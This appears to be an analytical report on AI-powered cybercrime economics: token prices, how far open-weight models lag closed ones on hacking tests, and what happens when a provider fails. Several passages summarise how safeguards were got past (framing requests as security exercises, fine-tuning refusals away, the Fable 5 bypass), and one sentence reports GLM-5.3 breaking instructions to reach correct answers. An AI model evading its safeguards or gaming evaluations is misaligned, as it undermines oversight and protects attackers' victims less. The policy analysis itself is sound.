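Some criminals may already have more victims than they can handle. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance companies. Most saw large increases in breaches in October 2026, many of them between 30 and 100%. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli security firm Sygnia, told Reuters that when an American company tried to pay a ransom it had agreed to, the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

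If criminals are short of people to collect ransoms, higher prices could reduce breaches without reducing ransoms. Suppose a gang breaches 30 companies a month but has time to negotiate with only 10. If higher token prices cut its breaches to 20, it can still negotiate with 10. Its breaches would have to fall by more than two-thirds before it lost any payments. It could also save money by buying fewer tokens, since a breach it has no time to follow up earns nothing.

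Segal's story is about a single gang, and the victim was one of the companies that Sygnia had been too busy to take on. The gang may have had another reason to stall. But other evidence also suggests that making money is harder than breaking in. The logs of the OALABS attacker contain a report, titled "Goldmine", in which Claude ranked the victims by how much money the attacker might get from them, but no confirmation that the attacker made any. Hughes and colleagues noticed forum users in 2026 who announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then complained that they could not make money from it. The researchers also describe the dull work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as one of the main barriers to expanding a criminal business.

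The rest of the Reuters survey is mixed. The security company Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents in October than a year earlier, but the number of severe ones stayed level. This would happen if attackers could break into more companies but could not take full advantage of them, or if AI mainly helped with easy targets. Two other firms, Sophos and Huntress, saw no increase in incidents.

Breaches that never lead to a ransom still do harm, because the breached company has to investigate and repair its systems. In the example above, a price rise would spare 10 companies a month that expense, even though the gang's income would stay the same.

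The shortage of labour may also be temporary. Carlini and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read each Enron employee's emails and describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly identified one employee who was having an affair, which a criminal could have used for blackmail. Processing the whole archive this way would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025. As models take over more of this work, tokens will make up a larger share of a gang's costs, which will make the gang more sensitive to their price.

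### Spending less without stopping

Attackers would look for savings if prices rose, but the calculations so far mostly assume that they would keep working in the same way. The smart-contract study shows how large these savings can be.

Better targeting is the simplest response. Xiao and colleagues used basic filters to narrow more than 9 million contracts to 23,500, which would have cost about $28,700 to scan at $1.22 each. A last filter removed contracts with less than $1,000 available to trade, which left 2,849 and cut the bill to $3,476. The researchers say an attacker could also use a contract's history and patterns in its code to skip those unlikely to have an exploitable flaw. An attacker who could rule out half of the 2,849 contracts without losing either of the two flaws would spend $1,738, and could then afford to pay a little over twice the original price.

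Higher prices would also change who gets attacked. GPT-5 found a flaw in about one in 1,400 smart contracts, at a cost of $1,738 per flaw. At that success rate, scanning is worthwhile only if the average exploit brings in more than $1,738. If the token price doubled, that minimum would double to $3,476. Attackers would then concentrate on richer targets, much as criminals concentrated on popular software before AI made obscure programs worth attacking.

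Attackers can also use a cheap model for most of the work and an expensive one only where an attack seems likely to succeed. Suppose an expensive model costs $5 per target, or $5,000 for 1,000 targets. An attacker could first check all 1,000 with a model that costs 50 cents per target, then use the expensive one on the 100 most promising, for a total of $1,000. If the expensive model's price doubled, the total would rise to $1,500, still far below the original $5,000. The attacker would lose some breaches because the cheap model would overlook some vulnerable targets. The number lost would depend on how good the cheap model is, which also determines whether open-weight models can replace closed ones.

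Attackers can already make these savings, and a careful one would have made some of them. But when tokens cost $4 per attempt, an attacker has little reason to spend an afternoon reducing the bill. A tenfold increase would make the effort worthwhile, and the attacker would keep the savings if prices later fell.

Attackers might also try to get more from each victim. Murray and colleagues calculate risk from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. In their models, AI increased risk through all four, and no single factor dominated. A price rise could reduce the first two but increase the last. Suppose it led to 10% fewer attackers and 20% fewer attacks by each remaining attacker, but damage per successful attack rose by 15% because they chose richer victims. Attacks would fall by 28%, but total damage by only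 17%.

### How quickly a price rise would wear off

Newer models need fewer tokens for the same attack, so a one-off price rise loses its effect over time. Xiao and colleagues compared four generations of Claude models and found that the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%. They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money as six months earlier. They also give a slower rate of decline, roughly 22% every two months.

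If token use keeps falling at a steady rate, the time it takes to cancel out a price rise is:

time = ln(price multiple) ÷ ln(factor by which token use falls in one period) × length of the period

For a doubling at the faster rate, this gives ln 2 ÷ ln 3.4 × 6 months, or about 3.4 months.

| Price rise | Time to cancel it at the faster rate | At the slower rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months |
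| 10 times | 11 months | 19 months |
| 70 times | 21 months | 34 months |

The yearly fall in test costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured implies similar times. Their figure already includes savings from using fewer tokens, so the two rates should not be multiplied.

The rates at which exploits became cheaper come from one kind of attack during a period of unusually fast progress. They also count only successful attempts, while most of the money is spent on failed ones. If failed attempts became cheaper at the faster rate too, the $3,476 scan would cost $6,952 just after prices doubled and about $2,070 six months later. If they didn't, most of the increase would remain.

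Targets can also become harder to attack. If software companies use the same models to fix the easiest flaws, attackers will need more tokens to find the ones that are left, and the effect of a price rise will last longer than the table suggests.

At the rates Xiao and colleagues measured, providers would have to raise the price per token to between 4 and 11 times its previous level every year to keep the cost of an exploit from falling. Providers have recently been cutting prices instead, so a buyer who needs fewer tokens for each job also pays less for each token.

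## Open-weight models as a cheaper substitute that arrives later

An attacker who can no longer afford a closed model can switch to an open-weight one. On hacking tests in 2026, the best open-weight models usually matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, and they cost less per task. They do worse on long attacks than on short tasks, so switching would hinder an attacker most when an agent has to work alone for hours. A price rise could deny an attacker the newest abilities for several months, but the attacker could still use open-weight models for everything they can already do.

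### How researchers measure the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, researchers take an open-weight model's test score and look for the first closed model that scored at least as high:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to match its score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag with an index of general ability. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag grows by a day every day until one does, so the lag at release, the figure most often published, is the lowest point.

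The measured lag also depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests for every period, because each test reflects the period in which it was made. Open-weight models would appear to have no lag on an old test if every new model gets a nearly perfect score on it.

For some attackers, open-weight models lag closed ones by less than the tests suggest, because testers often switch off a closed model's safeguards, which attackers can't do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, refused nothing. For an attacker who can't get past a closed model's refusals, an open-weight model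 may already be the most useful one available.

Switching models also takes time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time an attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute, and distinguishes both from an actual attack. An attacker who has built tools around Claude Code might need a few days to adapt them to another model, while one who has never set up an agent might need much longer.

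### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, has the most detailed measurement of the lag in hacking ability. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking when they came out.

The first part used 70 short tasks in areas such as web hacking, cryptography and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 three to ten years, and eight more than that. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The study gives less information about the hardest work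 because only eight tasks were at the top level.

The second part used cyber ranges. The main one, The Last Ones, is the simulated company network with 32 attack steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

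V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed models on this range by more than seven months. AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months excludes this result, so it describes the best open-weight model better than the cheapest one.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job, though either problem stops an attacker who needs a finished intrusion.

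In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The open-weight models were also cheaper to use, as AISI's comparison shows:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed model's cost as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
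| Task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

The range figures are the price of a full run, however far the model gets, and V4-Pro's $1.19 run makes less progress than the $85 one. The task figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they are a fair guide to what an attacker would save on easy work.

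AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### After the jump of April 2026

The first test of that came within weeks, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

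Kimi K3 did worst at the last stage of building an exploit. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code inside Chrome. The best closed models managed to run arbitrary code on the target for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Its overall score was 32%, higher than GLM-5.2's 24%, but partial progress on an exploit is of little use to an attacker.

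Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is more favourable. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on them at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve some in early 2026. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of hacking knowledge. Kimi K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tests, which use real targets.

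Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that it can build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model that could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

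GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, but that does not make it as capable as Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several hacking tests into one index for the research group Epoch AI and puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks, but Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke its instructions to reach correct answers in a separate evaluation.

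The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
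| AISI | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Barry | Several hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | Best at the time | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

It is unclear whether open-weight models' lag in hacking is still shrinking. AISI found that the lag fell clearly between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's later figure is higher than AISI's figures for short tasks, but it comes from different tests, so the difference may not mean that open-weight models have fallen further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than all the models in these hacking tests and may be closer to the frontier.

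### A steady lag and a widening gap

How much less an open-weight model can do than the best closed models depends on both how many months it lags and how fast models improve. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. By that measure, ability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best closed models of early 2026 could handle tasks that would take an expert a little over three hours.

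*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the same study, gives the lag of the open-weight model GLM-5 as 5.7 months too. A lag equal to the doubling time means that the open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long. If both numbers stayed the same, the gap in hours would keep growing:

| | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 3.2 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours |
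| After 5.7 months | 6.4 hours | 3.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| After 11.4 months | 12.8 hours | 6.4 hours | 6.4 hours |

The capability gap can widen even while the lag gets shorter. If the lag fell from eight months to six while the doubling time fell from ten months to five, the best closed model would go from handling tasks 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model can handle to tasks 2.3 times as long. Attackers with open-weight models would still become more dangerous, and sooner than before, even as their disadvantage against someone with the newest closed model grew.

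Because open-weight models' tokens are cheap, a larger token budget can make up part of the difference. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex retry the tasks it had failed, with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Some of that gain may come from having a second try. But if an open-weight model gained even half as much, a fivefold budget would be nearly enough to close a twofold gap. V4-Pro costs far less than a fifth of what Opus does, so it would still be cheaper with that budget. A larger budget isn't always enough, though, and GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of AISI's range even with 100 million tokens.

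### What it takes to run an open-weight model

The largest open-weight models do not fit on an ordinary computer. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and takes up 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It fits on one large server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least 20 of these chips at one byte per parameter, or at least ten if compressed to half a byte per parameter. It uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed but not the memory.

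An attacker can rent such a server, which has eight H200s, for $24 an hour ($3 per chip). The campaign against online shops ran for about 20 days and used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens. If one server could have kept up with the work, renting it for that long would have cost $11,520, or about $115 per breach instead of $50. Renting makes sense for an attacker who can keep the server busy day and night.

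Everyone else can pay a hosting company by the token. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as the provider of a closed model can, but some hosts seem to notice little in practice. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's hacking experiment with GLM-5.3, no provider refused the requests and no safeguard was triggered. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, as an attacker also could.

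Attackers may find the privacy of an open-weight model worth paying for. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an attacker who used closed models was "hiding in a panopticon" and might be exposed afterwards. A criminal who runs GLM-5.2 on eight H200s in a warehouse avoids that risk. Users can also remove the model's refusals by training it further, which Saxe considers trivial, and simple tricks often overcome them without any training. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time.

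Competition probably keeps most hosts' prices close to the cost of their computing. V4-Pro's price is less likely to reflect its cost. AISI calculated the $1.19 for a range run from DeepSeek's own price list, although it ran the model elsewhere, and DeepSeek could be selling at a loss to win customers. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, a run would cost about $12, a seventh of the price of a run with Opus, so the end of a subsidy would not make open-weight models expensive.

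Token prices leave out some of the costs of a weaker model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking instead of an API. It recommends comparing the total cost of reaching the same quality of result. Suppose a cheap model suggests 100 possible flaws for $10, and an expensive one suggests 20 for $200. Both lists contain the same five real flaws, and a person paid $25 an hour needs ten minutes to check each suggestion. Including checking, the cheap model costs $427 and the expensive one $283.

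### AISLE's test of small models

The best-known evidence that cheap models can replace closed ones for finding flaws has this weakness. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the security company AISLE gave eight cheap models a piece of the FreeBSD operating system containing a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight recognised the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The eight included a closed model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Fort is AISLE's founder and chief scientist, and AISLE sells a flaw-finding system that works with many models.

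Mythos Preview searched the operating system, found the flaw and built a working exploit. The small models received the faulty function by itself, with an explanation of which data came from the network, and only had to say what was wrong. Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* wrongly describes these as identical results for less than a thousandth of the price. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects to the use of short pieces of code with hints. Fort acknowledges that the scores are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

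A second test made the result look weaker still. Fort gave the models the repaired version of the function, and three of the open-weight models reported a flaw in all three runs. Their perfect score on the faulty code therefore proves little, because a model that calls all code vulnerable will never miss a flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right every time on both versions. The models also struggled with the subtler OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. GPT-OSS-120B worked out the whole problem, but Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

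False alarms matter much more when a model searches a whole program. Suppose 35 of 35,000 files contain a flaw. A model that catches all 35 but also flags half of the other files produces about 17,500 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take a person nearly 3,000 hours.

AISLE then ran a fairer test, described in Fort's *System Over Model*. The models had to read the entire 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, without being told where to look, and then review their own findings several times. GPT-OSS-120B found the flaw in all three runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in all three. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B found the flaw in two of three runs, and Qwen3 32B found it in one. Supplying the right function, as AISLE had done earlier, made the task easier, but the better small models could find the flaw without that help.

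AISLE also used GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, to scan the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. All its experiments that weekend cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and people with coding assistants examined the top 30 to 40. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and AISLE reported a 26-year-old memory error to the security team. Fort expects the scanner would miss most of the 15 flaws AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

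None of this tested whether small models can carry out an attack. When Fort asked them how to fit a long exploit into a small space, their answers included several approaches, but nobody tested those approaches. An attacker who switches to a cheap model therefore loses less ability to find flaws than to exploit them.

This also limits the argument by Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes, quoted in Compare the Cloud, that the cost of frontier models holds back attackers because searching for flaws means scanning enormous amounts of code. Scanning is the part that cheap models do best, so an attacker might need an expensive model only to build the exploit.

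### An operator who preferred DeepSeek

Some attackers already choose open-weight models. Unit 42 found a Chinese-speaking individual, who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan, controlling a DeepSeek agent through Telegram. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Unit 42 learned of the operation because the attacker had accidentally left the agent's workspace open to the internet. The workspace contained target lists, exploit scripts and records of the agent's work.

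Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that when the agent's first attack failed, it surveyed ten families of software, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for published exploits and moved on to more promising flaws. It tried to break into two kinds of workflow software by itself but failed because the targets required a login. The attacker had more success by hand, taking data from three Citrix systems and executing commands on 11 machines running Marimo, a programming tool.

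DeepSeek's limitations may not fully explain the failures, since a stronger model might also have failed against a system that required a password. The recorded session also dates from May 2026, before GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The case is better evidence of which models attackers are willing to use than of what open-weight models can do. This attacker had set up four other Chinese model families and had tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but used them only a little. Unit 42 thinks the attacker was comparing the products on the market. Nothing suggests that higher prices for closed models would have affected the operation.

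It is unclear whether a larger attack used an open-weight model. In July 2026, agents broke into 85 accounts on Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,564 personnel records in four days. Tenable says the operator used Hermes Agent, the same free software that ran knaithe's agent, together with another free program. But free agent software can run both closed and open-weight models, and Tenable does not say clearly which model the agents used.

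### Waiting for the same capability

Suppose an attacker could break into 80 of 1,000 online shops with a new closed model, the same 8% as in the September campaign, and 40 with the best open-weight model they can afford today. If the closed model's price rises beyond the attacker's budget, the number of breaches halves until an open-weight model matches the closed model, four to seven months after the closed model's release. If the price rises three months after release, the reduction lasts one to four months.

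The number of vulnerable shops will change in the meantime. If owners fix a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each month, about 52 of the original 80 shops will still be vulnerable after four months and 38 after seven. New weaknesses will also appear, and if they make three more shops vulnerable each month, the totals are 63 and 54. In that case, the attacker regains the same capability but can use it to break into between a fifth and a third fewer shops.

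How much the delay protects people therefore depends on how quickly they install fixes. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code days or weeks before users receive the update, and an attacker can use a strong model to compare the old and new versions and find the flaw. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this interval in Firefox.

The model successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, by building a web page that read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. In total, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, much of it on preliminary tests and a realistic environment. They spent about as much on Chrome but never succeeded in attacking it.

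The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 version, so later attacks should be harder. But the experiment shows that patching during the lag gives only partial protection, because an attacker with an open-weight model does not need last spring's flaws if new fixes keep revealing others.

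The delay before an open-weight substitute arrives helps most when defenders use the stronger closed models to find flaws first and users install the fixes promptly. It does little for a shop that never updates its software, since the shop will still have the same weakness when the open-weight model arrives, and the attack will probably be cheaper by then.

### What keeps the lag short

Distillation, in which open-weight developers train their models on closed models' answers, may partly explain the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explanation, and Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Distilled models may be weaker at hacking because closed models refuse many hacking requests and so give few examples of the hardest work. That would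 also fit open-weight models' longer lag in hacking than in general ability.

A distilled model is not always weaker than the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test with ten hacking scenarios, including taking over an account at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, which Z.ai allegedly distilled to make it. Z.ai could hardly have copied Mythos Preview's exploit-building ability directly, because only selected partners had access to that model, although other strong models such as GPT-5.5 were available.

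Higher token prices would do little to stop distillation. A developer that needed 10 billion tokens of answers would pay $200,000 at $20 per million tokens, and $400,000 if the price doubled. Resellers offer the same tokens for less. Identity checks and limits on bulk use would be a greater obstacle than the price. If closed models became unavailable, developers that rely on them would have to produce more of their own training data, which could slow open-weight progress.

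Developers also need money to train models. CAISI (2026) reports that Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and that its annual revenue has doubled every year since 2022. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, when the company was worth $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Investors are paying for future growth, and a fall in the share price would make it harder to raise money for training. A price rise on closed models would help Z.ai, because customers would look for something cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) includes one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

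Money alone is not enough to secure an open-weight substitute if developers keep their best weights private. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly done so, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). But the delay was short, and the weights were out by autumn.

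The Chinese government could cause longer delays. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests Beijing wants releases to continue. But a licence requirement would also let officials hold back a model with unusually strong hacking skills.

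If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, attackers could keep using the models they had already downloaded but would depend on developers elsewhere for newer ones. The best American open-weight model in early December 2026 was Amazon Ergo, which was 175 days behind the closed frontier in general ability when its weights came out, according to Raschka. That put Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its lag in hacking could be longer or shorter, but based on general ability, the loss of all new Chinese models would lengthen an attacker's wait by months rather than years.

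## What would happen if a provider failed or withdrew its models

If one provider closed, most attackers who used its models would probably move to a rival's model or an open-weight one. Attacks might fall for a few weeks or months and then recover, as denial-of-service attacks did when police closed services that sold them cheaply. A failure could also help attackers if someone stole or published the provider's model weights, or if nobody took over its efforts to catch misuse. Real interruptions have been too short and too narrow to show which of these would happen. The best-known one took Anthropic's newest public model offline for 19 days in June 2026.

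### Five ways to lose access

A company that cannot pay its debts does not have to close. Under US law, a company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy can keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. In Chapter 7, a trustee closes the company and sells what it owns. Users can also lose access to a model while its provider is financially healthy, if a government orders the provider to cut off access or the provider decides to withhold the model. A provider that is short of money may stay open but ration use of its models.

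| Event | Attackers who use the service | Weights | Chips | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insolvency, service sold | Keep access, perhaps at new prices | Pass to the buyer | Mostly stay in use | Depends on the buyer |
| Insolvency, service closed | Lose access, paid or stolen | Go to whoever buys the assets | Return to their owners or go on sale | Ends |
| Government order | Lose the models the order covers | Stay with the company | Run other models | Continues on other models |
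| Company withholds models | Keep current models but get no new ones | Stay with the company | Run older models or research | Continues |
| Funding squeeze | Pay more or get less | Stay with the company | Company rents fewer | May shrink |

Rationing would have the least effect on attackers who avoid paying by using API keys stolen from business customers. A company short of computing capacity would probably cut free users and flat-rate subscribers first and protect the business customers who pay by the token, so keys stolen from those customers would keep working.

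### Why an insolvent provider would probably keep running

An insolvent provider's service would usually be worth more if it kept running. Anthropic's customers pay several times what their computing costs, so a buyer who took over its models without its debts could make a profit almost immediately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell Claude through their clouds and would be obvious bidders. After such a sale, the only change for attackers might be new terms of service.

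The buyer would have to move quickly, though, because customers mostly pay for the newest models. If a court took a year to approve a sale, most would have switched to better ones by then.

Anthropic has raised enough money to cover its near-term commitments. It raised $65 billion from investors in late May 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and another $81 billion from its share sale in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The November sale alone raised more than the $69.8 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the 12 months after September. Roughly $825 billion more is due later, and Anthropic can pay that only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending.

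OpenAI depends more on investors, but it makes a gross profit on what it sells. If investors stopped funding it, it could cut research and free use and still serve its paying customers. A funding crisis at either company would therefore probably lead to rationing and slower research long before it closed the API.

Several providers could run short of money at the same time if investors lost confidence in AI as a whole. Attackers would then have fewer rival services to turn to. New open-weight models might also be released more slowly, since their developers need investors too.

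### Who would end up with the weights

A bankruptcy trustee's job is to raise money for creditors, and a frontier model's weights could be among a failed provider's most valuable assets. The trustee might sell them to the highest bidder even if another bidder would be more careful with them. A buyer that rents out computing power might even publish the weights, since a free model would bring customers to its machines. Attackers would then have a frontier model that nobody could withdraw, and they could train it to stop refusing their requests.

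Theft is also a risk because weights are easy to copy. Techzine gives an estimate of 2 to 10 trillion parameters for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At one byte per parameter, that is 2 to 10 terabytes, which would take about 4 to 22 hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A thief would need at least 15 to 71 H200 chips to run the model. At $3 an hour per chip, the chips would cost $45 to $213 an hour, which a ransomware group could afford.

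Guarding weights is hard even for a rich company. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). It also tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A bankrupt company would have less money to protect its weights, and its security staff would be looking for other jobs.

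A thief who stole a closed model would have an advantage over other attackers only until an open-weight model matched it, probably four to seven months after the closed model's release. The advantage would last longer if the thief stole the model before its release.

### Idle chips

A provider's closure would free up a lot of computing capacity, which could make open-weight models cheaper to run. If the rental price of an H200 fell by 30%, from $3 an hour to $2.10, running the campaign against online shops on one rented server would cost $8,064 instead of $11,520. The cost per breach would fall from about $115 to about $81, which is still more than the roughly $50 the campaign is thought to have spent on tokens. Hosted open-weight models would probably get cheaper too.

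Chip rental prices might not fall that far, because rivals would need more chips to serve any customers who switched to them. If computing were as scarce as it was for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, someone would soon rent whatever chips a failed provider gave up.

Most of Anthropic's computing goes into research and development, and nobody would have to replace that work to serve its customers. Chips would be cheapest if the provider failed because demand for AI was falling everywhere, since its rivals would then have spare chips too.

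### What stops when nobody is watching

Closed providers see attacks that nobody else can see. That is how Anthropic caught the espionage campaign of September 2025 and the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It has also promised to give the US government its threat reports before publishing them.

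If Anthropic's service closed, the company could no longer ban accounts, but its former customers would still be active. A banned attacker who opened an account with a rival would look like any other new customer, unless Anthropic had passed on its records. An attacker who moved to an open-weight model on a rented server might leave no trace that a model developer could see. Unit 42 only found the operator who preferred DeepSeek because the agent's workspace was open to the internet.

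A failed provider's records could become dangerous. Thirty days of prompts from security researchers would probably describe unfixed security flaws, and a careless trustee or a thief could expose them all at once.

A provider running short of money could be worse for misuse monitoring than one shutting down completely. The staff who investigate misuse bring in no revenue, so a company trying to save money might cut their jobs while continuing to sell access to its models, including to attackers.

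### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

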